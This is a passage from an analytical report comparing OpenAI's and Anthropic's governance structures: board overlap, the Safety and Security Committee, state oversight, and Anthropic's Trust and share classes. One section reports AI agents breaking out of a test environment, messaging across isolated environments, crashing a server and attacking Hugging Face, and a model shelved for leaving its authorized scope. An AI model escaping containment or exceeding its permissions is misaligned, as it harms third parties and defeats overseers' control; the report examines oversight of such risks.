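Coles and colleagues' measure gives Fried's argument some support. Nine of the eleven directors joined with or after Altman's return, for a co-option score of 0.82, compared with an average of 0.47. D'Angelo is the only independent director left from before Altman's return, and he makes up 9 percent of the board, against an average of 35 percent. But any company that replaced most of its board in a crisis would get a similar score, and the measure depends only on when directors joined. Christiano counts as co-opted,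 for example, but the OpenAI Foundation introduced him as someone prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions, and he has spent much of his career on the risk that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

"Selected by Altman" therefore overstates his role. He probably could have blocked Taylor or Summers, and he has been able to vote on every director who has joined since March 2024. Research on co-option suggests that this influence matters even if he never proposed a name. Directors who hire a chief executive seem to judge him more strictly than those who join after he is hired. Taylor and Summers are an unusual case because they joined the board under a settlement that already included his return.

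### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of its business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and later hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's are all of humanity. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company to keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI changed its plan, and on 28 October 2025 both attorneys general let the new version go ahead, with conditions.

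Investors now hold ordinary shares in OpenAI Group instead of claims on capped profits. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 percent of the shares (then worth about $130 billion), Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held 47 percent. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

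The Foundation can appoint and remove the Group's directors through a separate class of shares, Class N. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) explains that the Foundation would keep this control even if it sold its 26 percent stake. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the Foundation's written approval before the Group changes its mission, sells the business or creates any other share that votes on directors. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot override the Foundation. The Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares, but it must notify Bonta at least 21 days before agreeing to give up control.

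This arrangement protects the Foundation against investors better than the old one did, but it also gives the Foundation a reason to think like an investor. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion. If it halted a release and the Group's value fell by 5 percent, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion on paper, roughly ten times what it planned to spend in the year from March 2026. Even a director with no shares and no seat at the Group might hesitate, since the money would have paid for medical research and other causes she considers part of the mission.

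The conditions are meant to address this. On safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Group must also give the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles disputes about what is reasonable. But the Foundation can use that power only if its directors ask for more than the Group's executives want to give, and nearly all of those directors also sit on the Group's board.

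The attorneys general depend on OpenAI as well. Bonta relied on information from the company when he agreed not to object, and reserved his rights in case it was wrong. Senior executives must meet his office every quarter, and the Foundation must pay for experts he hires to review major transactions. The memorandum opens with the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California, and its first condition is that the headquarters stay there, so the state has an interest in pleasing the company it supervises. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent, but they could change it together. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked for changes.

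### Eleven directors, two boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board. They owe their loyalty to the mission when they act for the Foundation, but when they act for the Group they must weigh the mission against shareholders' interests on everything except safety and security. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", but it also means that the Foundation's directors are mostly overseeing themselves. If the Foundation's board decides by majority, the two directors who serve only on the Foundation would need the votes of four of the other nine to remove anyone from the Group's board.

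Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but she worried that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The memorandum requires these directors to take yearly training on their two sets of duties. One of the trainers is the Group's chief compliance officer, who works for the company that the Foundation is supposed to supervise.

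Both attorneys general wanted a little more separation between the two boards within a year. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors who don't serve on the Group's board, including Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI met that condition when Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. It's less clear whether the appointment meets California's condition, which requires "at least one current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano wasn't a director when OpenAI signed. OpenAI had also written that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone, which sounds like moving someone who already sat on both boards. That would have left eight people on both boards instead of nine.

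*OpenAI Report Card* counts the condition as met but says that Christiano's appointment, coming after an uproar over safety, looks more like a public relations move. Even if that is so, the appointment gives the Foundation some of the technical judgment that its board lacked. Christiano led alignment research, work on making AI systems do what people intend, at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the US government centre that tests advanced models, but he must now stay out of its work on OpenAI and all of its model evaluations, so the government has lost some of his technical judgment.

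### The Safety and Security Committee in 2026

The committee belongs to the Foundation and reviews how the Group develops and releases models. It can require the Group to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model falls within the company's own limits. A contract gives it the right to approve the Group's actions on safety and security. Kolter may attend all meetings of the Group's board, and he receives the directors' regular materials and anything else they are given about safety. He can therefore know as much as those directors, but he has no guarantee of learning what management hasn't told them.

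The power to delay a release is a better tool than dismissing the chief executive, as the board did in 2023, because one delayed product gives staff much less reason to follow him. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other releases. He said it had met no pushback. The company may have accepted the committee's authority, or the committee may never have asked for a delay that would do the company much harm. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models were involved or why.

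In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain describes several warnings. As early as May, staff had noticed agents from supposedly separate environments exchanging messages. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it wasn't required. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. It isn't known whether anyone told the committee about any of this. The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped, because the models had not been released. Its wider right to approve actions on safety and security might have helped, but OpenAI has not explained how it interprets those words.

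OpenAI afterwards gave the committee oversight of its investigation. In August the company paused some model training and testing, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In September it paused training of its latest models again, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). It is not publicly known whether the committee ordered, approved or only heard about any of these decisions. They show that OpenAI will sometimes accept a costly delay, but they don't show that an enforcer can impose one.

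The committee's weakness is probably its lack of staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full time for the Foundation on overseeing the Group, although the Foundation has hired people to give away money. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Group is "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role. But if he sees safety as the Group's job, the committee will find it harder to ask for its own staff. Stokel-Walker notes that under OpenAI's procedures, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee therefore has to step in if it disagrees.

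### Musk's lawsuit and the public enforcers

If the Foundation's directors don't enforce the mission, someone outside has to. Elon Musk tried to as a donor, but on 18 May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, so nobody decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. Few people have given a charity enough money to claim a personal grievance, fewer can pay for a trial of this size, and someone who waits for clear evidence may miss the deadline for suing.

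Musk had a strong interest in enforcing OpenAI's commitment, but he also runs a competing AI company and would gain from harming OpenAI whether or not the public benefited. He might have settled for terms that helped him and did nothing for safety. Although he lost, his lawsuit made public much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's board, including Kolter's account of the committee and many of the directors' business ties, and other enforcers can use this evidence.

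The attorneys general can sue without having been harmed themselves. Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI at the start of October, and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. The company replied that every major laboratory has faced the same problem, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

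The lawsuit suggests that California's interest in keeping OpenAI has not captured its attorney general. But Bonta filed it four months after the attack, and a court may take years to decide it. According to the Associated Press, the case rests on general laws against nuisance and deception, which would apply even to a company with no mission. Bonta is asking a judge for the kind of changes that the Foundation's committee can already require.

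## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and what it needs from the company

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors, and none of the trustees is a director. At OpenAI, directors elect their own successors, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board they are meant to supervise. According to Anthropic, its first investment contracts, in 2021, already provided for a similar body, a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company redesigned the committee with the help of law professors and outside lawyers.

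### One share and most of the board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which pursues an aim instead of benefiting particular people, so it has no beneficiaries who can sue neglectful trustees, as an ordinary trust does. Its aim, like the company's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But the trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance that aim against shareholders' financial interests rather than put it first. A trustee who thinks a delay would cost investors too much can therefore oppose it without breaching their duty.

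The trustees' power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which Anthropic created when it closed a funding round in 2023. At first it let them elect one of the company's five directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed the arrangement as the company's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The Trust would elect a majority within four years regardless. The board now has seven seats, four of them for Class T directors. The Trust's stock has been a single share since September 2026. It carries no right to profits and generally no vote on anything beyond electing these directors.

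Anthropic justifies the Trust by arguing that companies affect people who have no dealings with them. Customers and suppliers can refuse a bad bargain, but the public can't charge an AI company for the risks it creates. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which gives directors a strong incentive to put shareholders first, even at a public benefit corporation. The Trust is meant to be a shareholder that has votes but no money at stake. Anthropic phased in the Trust's powers because it thought a young company works best with few people to consult, and because it wanted time to correct mistakes in what it called an experiment.

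Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, on terms that qualify the Trust's power to choose a majority of the board. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. It elects three of them by itself, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, and nominates the fourth, but it can appoint or remove that director only with the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control the committee. Its members include Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, its chairperson and the chief executive's sister, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Stock exchange rules would normally leave nominations to independent directors, but Nasdaq exempts companies in which one holder or group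 has most of the votes, as Anthropic's founders do.

The shareholders elect the remaining three directors, which in practice means the founders do. In a dispute between the founders and the trustees, each side would have chosen three directors, and both would have accepted the seventh. That director might well judge fairly, but a candidate known for opposing the founders is unlikely to get through the committee.

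### From the trustees to a decision

The trustees have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If they lost confidence in Dario Amodei, the current chief executive, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected that he should be removed. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace three of them but would need the committee's consent to replace the fourth. Four of the seven directors would then have to vote for the dismissal, and Amodei and his sister hold two of the other seats. In 2023, OpenAI's directors needed only to agree among themselves to dismiss their chief executive. Anthropic's procedure makes a rushed dismissal less likely, but it gives a chief executive more time to rally the staff.

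New directors might not do what the trustees want either. Directors owe their duties to the company as a whole, whoever elected them, so a director who voted to delay a model only because the trustees told her to would breach those duties. She would have to conclude for herself that the delay struck the right balance between shareholders and the public. Unlike OpenAI Group's directors, Anthropic's are not instructed to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, so they can properly count a large enough commercial loss against a precaution.

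The Trust has an advisory role in model releases. Before a release, trustees have reportedly received one report on the model's dangerous capabilities and another on its safeguards. The company also consults them about changes to its safety policy, which the board approves. A trustee alarmed by either report could object or ask a director to raise the matter. It isn't clear, though, that the directors decide on releases. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that release decisions go to the board. If management makes them, the trustees are two steps away from the decision, and they probably couldn't replace a director before the model was out.

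Anthropic would say that this misunderstands the Trust's purpose. In 2023 it wrote that it didn't expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected them to concentrate on extreme events and long-range questions, such as ensuring that executives have good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first. The idea is that executives who answer to a board with directors chosen by the trustees will usually make the right decision without instructions. This could work if the trustees choose directors well and replace them when necessary. It depends almost entirely on appointments, which Frazier called "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

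### Seats, information and pay

Anthropic's board chose the five original trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Trustees now elect their own successors. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about each appointment and consider their views, but need not follow them. Even so, a candidate whom the chief executive distrusts starts at a disadvantage, and the trustees making the choice were themselves chosen by the founders or by people the founders chose.

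Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and colleagues present this as accountability, because trustees have to keep satisfying their peers. No executive votes on renewals, which protects a trustee better than a contract the company could let lapse. But a year is short for someone who needs to learn how the company tests its models, and the other trustees can decline to renew a difficult trustee without giving a reason.

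The trust agreement also gives the right to sue over the trustees' conduct only to the company and to groups of shareholders who have owned enough of its stock for long enough. The people the trustees restrain could therefore sue them for being too strict, but would have no reason to sue them for being too lenient. The public, whom the trustees are there to protect, has no right to sue under the agreement.

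A separate agreement entitles the trustees to any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. On paper this is a strong right, and better than what OpenAI's directors had in 2023. Anthropic may refuse a request to protect confidential customer information, or if the expense would clearly exceed the benefit to the Trust. Either exception could matter in a dispute about a dangerous model, where the best evidence might be confidential information about customers' misuse of it. Morley and colleagues don't explain who settles a disagreement over a refusal. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board settles such disagreements.

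They also don't mention what the trustees are paid, or whether the Trust has its own staff and lawyers. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic's success, but a fee from the company would still give them something to lose. Legal advice would matter most if the trustees and the founders fell out. The agreements are complicated, and the lawyers who know them best worked for Anthropic. Two of the three who described the Trust are partners at Wilson Sonsini, one of the law firms named on the company's stock-market filing. The trustees can presumably use their right to resources to hire other lawyers, but they would be asking Anthropic to pay for advice on opposing it.

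The trustees must also get advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found this requirement in the company's certificate of incorporation, which sets out the rights of each class of shares. The introduction to a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), credits the Trust with the power to stop company decisions, which seems to overstate a right to notice. Trustees who are warned in time can ask their directors to vote against a transfer, but they can't forbid it themselves.

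In early October 2026 the trust agreement was still secret, as was a voting agreement that the Trust had apparently signed, which loops thought might oblige it to appoint directors in certain ways. Secrecy weakens the Trust even if the terms are good, because outsiders who don't know what the trustees are entitled to can't notice when the company fails to provide it.

### Three years of appointments

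| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | The Trust gains the right to elect one of five directors, and Anthropic's board names five trustees |
| December 2023 | Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, leaves the Trust |
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, leaves the Trust |
| May 2024 | The Trust elects its first director, Jay Kreps, head of the data company Confluent |
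| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins the company's board |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns from the board |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joins the Trust |
| August 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, leaves the Trust for a job at Anthropic |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joins the Trust |

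The Trust was slow to use its power at first. The original plan was for it to choose its first director in 2023, but Kreps joined the board in May 2024, after two of the five original trustees had left. Anthropic's announcement of the Trust mentioned "time- and funding-based milestones" without listing them, so readers couldn't tell from it whether the trustees were late. The Trust later elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Anthropic announced that it had also elected Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic didn't say who had appointed Liddell, but loops infers that it was the Trust, since the other seats belonged to shareholders.

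With those four directors, the Trust had elected a majority of the board, well within the promised four years. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. The Trust still had a majority of the seats, but the remaining directors were three it had elected and three elected by shareholders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, has the deciding vote in a tie unless he has a conflict of interest, so he could have settled an even split over a model release.

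Nothing in the published rules suggests that Anthropic caused this vacancy, and the trustees could apparently have filled it themselves. They may have been waiting for the new structure that came with the stock-market listing, or they may have struggled to find someone. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that two of the Trust's own five seats were open before Stubbs arrived, and one remained open afterwards. For part of the autumn, three people held the right to choose most of the directors of a company that investors had valued at $965 billion in May. A trust that leaves its own seats empty loses influence to the people who work at the company every day, whether or not the founders wanted that.

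Cuéllar's seat was the one still open. He left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, much as Fidji Simo went from OpenAI's board to its management. The rule against financial interests applies to serving trustees, so it doesn't prevent a trustee from acquiring one by leaving for a job at the company. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee, but a reputation for being difficult would be unlikely to help a remaining trustee get one.

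### A governance body or a safety body

The 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that the secret trust agreement left the trustees with no real power. It added that this could have happened unintentionally, because such a document is hard to write well. A later note on the essay acknowledged that the election of Kreps answered part of the criticism. The directors who followed him answered more of it. The Trust can clearly appoint directors, but it is much less certain that it would use its power against the founders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the press that the Trust could hold Anthropic accountable on issues such as safety only up to a point.

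Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger who defended Sam Altman's dismissal under the name thezvi, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The appointments support him. Anthropic describes the trustees' fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October 2026 the four trustees were Bernanke, Stubbs, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization and is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. None of them had made a career in AI safety. The directors are similar. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan were all known for running companies, and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, left the board when Kreps joined.

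The company can reasonably answer that many of the risks it worries about aren't technical. Anthropic appointed Bernanke for his judgment about economic disruption. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines in an industry that must prove its products are safe before selling them, and that experience may be more useful to a board than another machine-learning expert's. Stubbs spent his career testing claims against data. Experienced people may also find it easier to stand up to a chief executive than a young researcher would. The board also has a safety and risk committee, and the Trust elected Hastings, the board's lead independent director.

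Departing trustees have spoken well of the company. Zachary Robinson, one of the original five, said in a farewell statement published by Anthropic that it "remains in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission." He probably meant it, and he had seen far more than outsiders have. But people rarely criticize a company in a statement it publishes for them, and Robinson was expressing confidence in the leaders the Trust is supposed to check. The trustees' advice may have changed important decisions in private, but there seems to be no public case in which they opposed management and prevailed. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell from the trustees' record whether they have had little to object to or don't object even when they have reason to.

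Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for a long time, and the Trust to take over once enough of them have left. The trustees and their knowledge of AI would then matter far more than they do now. They would have to judge a new chief executive whom they may know less well than the founders, at a company whose models will probably be much more dangerous than today's.

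## Who can change or dissolve Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's trustees can choose most of the company's directors, but stockholders can take that power away. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it described "failsafe" provisions that would allow changes to the Trust without the trustees' consent if large enough supermajorities of stockholders agreed. The required supermajorities would grow as the Trust gained power. Morley and colleagues presented this override as protection for stockholders against the trustees' actions. Neither they nor Anthropic's announcement gave the percentages.

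Trustees who elect their own successors could go badly wrong, so there is a case for letting someone overrule them. According to Fortune (2026), only three companies have ever installed mission guardians with power over investors, and one of those "ended in spectacular failure". Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, accepted in 2024 that another group should perhaps be able to intervene if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate, but he objected to the secrecy. AI Lab Watch argued that outsiders couldn't assess the failsafe without knowing the thresholds and who held the votes, and that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might easily reach a supermajority. Stein-Perlman couldn't see how publishing the percentages would harm Anthropic much, unless they were embarrassingly low.

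### The thresholds in the 2024 certificate

He soon found some percentages in the company's certificate of incorporation, which he obtained from the State of Delaware. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, stockholders could approve a change to the Trust's rights in either of two ways. Both became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust was due to gain the right to elect three of the five directors.

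| Who approves | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and investors, voting as separate groups | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of the Series A shares and of the other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |
| All voting stock, counted together | 75% | 85% |

Preferred shares are the kind investors buy in private funding rounds. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI safety, led Anthropic's first such round, Series A. That may be why Series A holders had their own vote. The counts left out the Trust's votes and all non-voting shares. This weakens the worry about Amazon and Google, because Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting stock.

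Suppose that in early 2026 the directors elected by the trustees delay a model, and the founders want to end the Trust's power. For illustration, say the founders hold 20 of every 100 votes, Series A investors 10, later investors 50, and employees and others 20. If the founders agree among themselves, they need half of the Series A votes and three-quarters of the later investors' votes. The smallest successful coalition would hold 58 votes (15 from founders, 5 from Series A and 38 from later investors), none of them from employees. Without the founders' support, the investors would need 85 votes, which the founders could block by voting no.

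The real founders could probably have stopped them too. The seven each hold between 241 million and 246 million ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei owns about 2 percent of the company. Since the founders' holdings are similar, the seven own roughly 14 percent. The partners' stock didn't count, so the founders' share of the votes would have been larger, and anything above 15 percent was enough to block.

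The founders in the example would also need the board's support, because a change to the Trust's part of the certificate required the approval of at least 75 percent of the directors. On a board of seven that means six, so at least three of the four directors chosen by the Trust would have to vote to weaken it. AI Lab Watch thought this would protect the Trust very well against changes to the certificate. But the company described a failsafe that works without the trustees' consent, which is hard to reconcile with an override that needs the votes of the Trust's own directors. Stein-Perlman suspected that this description referred to the trust agreement, which he couldn't see. He later wrote that he tentatively found the certificate's thresholds reasonable, though he still wanted Anthropic to publish the agreement.

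### Where an override could be hidden

Anthropic amended its certificate again in September 2026, before its stock-market listing. In the new version, loops found no provision that would let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's Class T share into an ordinary one would require the Trust's consent and the approval of supermajorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any mechanism for dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement.

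This seems to contradict the thresholds that Stein-Perlman found, but the 2024 certificate already contained the consent rule, and he had noticed that it fitted badly with the amendment clause. He thought that, read literally, the certificate prevented Anthropic from disempowering the Trust for as long as the Trust kept its stock, a reading he called crazy. The user loops doesn't discuss the amendment clause, so Anthropic may have removed the thresholds in September, or the two readers may have read different clauses of much the same document.

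Delaware law makes it likely that loops was right about where to look. Holders of a class of shares get their own vote on any amendment that would make that class's rights worse, whatever the certificate provides. The board must also propose an amendment before stockholders can vote on it. The Trust held the only Class T share and chose most of the directors, so it could probably have blocked a hostile amendment at both stages.

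An override that works against unwilling trustees therefore has to exist before a dispute starts. For example, a clause in the trust agreement could let a supermajority of stockholders rewrite the trustees' instructions or replace the trustees. New trustees could then give the consent that the certificate requires. The Trust would then be only as secure as the unpublished trust agreement, and for three years outsiders had been able to check only the certificate, which probably mattered less.

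### Five classes of shares

loops expected Anthropic to change the certificate once more just before the listing, and in a more interesting way. Anthropic described the new structure in the registration statement it filed on 26 October 2026, and trading began on 19 November.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
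| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing the Class T directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company organized by the founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1 percent of all votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General matters include electing the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Class N shares generally turn into Class A when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so buyers may gain votes that the partners don't have today. Even then, all the Class A shares together will carry only 49.9 percent of the vote on general matters.

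The number of votes attached to the founders' share adjusts so that it always equals 50.1 percent of the total, according to Libnanews's summary of the final prospectus. The proportion stays the same even if Anthropic issues new shares or the founders sell most of their own. Investors therefore cannot gain influence by buying more of the company, as they usually can elsewhere.

Amodei and the other continuing founders jointly control the Class F share. Each has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides, so any four of the seven can direct the share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders can't agree, the 50.1 percent is generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders decide. The founders can also vote their personal Class A shares as they like.

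The founders have been united so far. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that they left OpenAI in 2020 and were still together more than five years later. Their unity makes a deadlock less likely, and makes three of them less likely to side with the trustees against Amodei and persuade a fourth.

### What founders and employees can do together

The founders can't abolish the Trust with their 50.1 percent alone. Libnanews reports that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment, separate from the general vote. But Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust without outside investors. This is probably one of the limited matters on which the employees' Class E shares vote.

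Mowshowitz and loops can both be right, because loops described the certificate in force in early October and Mowshowitz described the company that investors were about to buy. Mowshowitz's reading is the better guide to the period since the listing. The Trust isn't necessarily safe from the founders, although other summaries of the prospectus present the founders' votes and the Trust's power over the board as two separate kinds of control. They are separate in ordinary business, when the founders can't elect the Trust's directors and the trustees can't vote on a merger.

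In the delayed-model example, overruling the Trust might include taking away its right to elect directors, as it apparently did under the earlier failsafe. If so, before the listing the founders would have needed investors from two groups and at least three directors chosen by the Trust, assuming the certificate's thresholds still applied. After the listing, Amodei would need at least three other founders (perhaps more, if this decision requires a larger majority) and enough of the employees. Neither the trustees nor the investors who held 60 of the 100 votes in the earlier example would have a say.

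The new rules therefore protect the Trust better against investors but worse against insiders. Pension funds and hedge funds that think the trustees are holding back profits can sell their shares or complain. But the Trust is supposed to check the decisions of the founders and staff, and a similar coalition of a chief executive and his employees defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign, which would have lost many of them money and time, whereas Anthropic's would only have to vote.

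On the other hand, many of Anthropic's employees joined because they worry about the dangers of AI, and the founders would have to persuade them to take power away from the body created to guard against those dangers. A determined minority could protect the Trust if the rules require, say, 85 percent of employees to agree. The protection is much weaker if half is enough, since at OpenAI, which had also recruited people with a mission, 97 percent of staff signed the letter supporting their chief executive.

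Employees' financial interests and management's staffing decisions also affect this vote. Class E shares carry no right to profits, but most employees presumably hold ordinary shares or options too, and these would lose value if the Trust's directors delayed an important model. Management decides whom to hire and dismiss, so over time it shapes who votes. A salesperson who joined in 2027 because of the share price may see the Trust quite differently from a researcher who joined in 2021 because of safety.

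The listing has made it harder to remove the Trust quietly. Stein-Perlman had asked Anthropic to commit to announcing any changes to the Trust or its powers. A listed company must tell its shareholders in advance about a vote to amend its certificate of incorporation, and Anthropic would almost certainly have to report the loss of a body that chooses most of its directors. That would give customers and regulators a chance to react. But Anthropic doesn't have to tell any official first, whereas California's attorney general must be told before the OpenAI Foundation gives up control of its business.

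### When few founders remain

The founders' control is meant to end when most of them have gone. Libnanews reports that if Anthropic has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment. The share would therefore last at least 540 days, or about eighteen months, after the departure that triggers the process. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the share.

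With three founders left, the process doesn't start, and two founders make a majority. If Dario and Daniela Amodei were two of the three, they could together direct 50.1 percent of the general vote, except on decisions that need a larger majority. The founders' share of the vote doesn't shrink as founders leave, so each one who stays gains power.

Once the Class F share is gone, Class A shareholders will elect the directors the Trust doesn't choose, and the Trust will continue to choose its own directors if its share still exists. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms ending in different years. Companies have used such staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, since a buyer needs at least two elections to replace most of the directors.

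A staggered board could slow the trustees down too. Under Delaware law, shareholders can remove members of such a board only for serious misconduct or a similar cause, unless the certificate provides otherwise. If Anthropic's certificate keeps the Trust's right to remove its directors at any time, staggered terms will hardly affect the Trust. Without that right, a trustee who lost confidence in a director might have to wait up to three years to remove them, and by then the company would probably have replaced its models several times.

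The filing also covers the possibility that the Trust loses its share. According to The Standard, even if the share went to a holder with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. The public cannot enforce those provisions.

### Who can sue

As Anthropic's lawyers described it in 2023, the trust agreement let only the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders sue the trustees. AI Lab Watch thought this sounded like an easy way for Anthropic or its stockholders to subvert the Trust. Stein-Perlman expected most of their power over the Trust to come from the agreement, especially the right to enforce it.

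Lawsuits seem to pose a limited threat to the trustees. A judge could only hold them to the terms of the agreement, and courts are usually reluctant to second-guess trustees who use their discretion honestly. A shareholder who sued because Anthropic's trustees had elected a cautious director would have to show that nobody could reasonably have balanced the mission against stockholders' interests that way. An override is far more dangerous to the trustees because its users need no reason.

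Even a weak lawsuit from Anthropic can discourage part-time trustees. They would have to find lawyers, hand over their messages and testify under oath, in a case that might outlast several of their one-year terms. If Anthropic paid for their defence, it would be funding both sides of the case. Otherwise, trustees with no stake in the company would be risking their own money for the public's benefit.

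Someone who thought the trustees too lenient might conceivably qualify to sue. The Straits Times reported that the founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. If the agreement still has the same terms, a foundation that received enough of this stock and held it long enough might be able to sue the trustees for neglecting the mission. A foundation whose grants depended on Anthropic's share price would be tempted to leave the trustees alone, as the OpenAI Foundation might be tempted to leave its own business alone. But no other likely plaintiff would have a better reason to sue the trustees for being too lenient.

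The trustees might sue if the founders used the override improperly. They would have to act quickly, because once they were replaced, the right to sue on the Trust's behalf would pass to their successors, who would have little reason to challenge the override that gave them their seats.

### An override that nobody uses

Nobody is known to have used an override against the Trust. Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that this proves little, because the threat alone could stop the trustees from opposing the stockholders. One reader replied that the Trust isn't "powerless" just because others can constrain it, any more than a US president is powerless because Congress can impeach her. That is a fair objection to the word, but the Trust was set up partly to check the founders and employees who can overrule it, and supervising Congress isn't the president's job.

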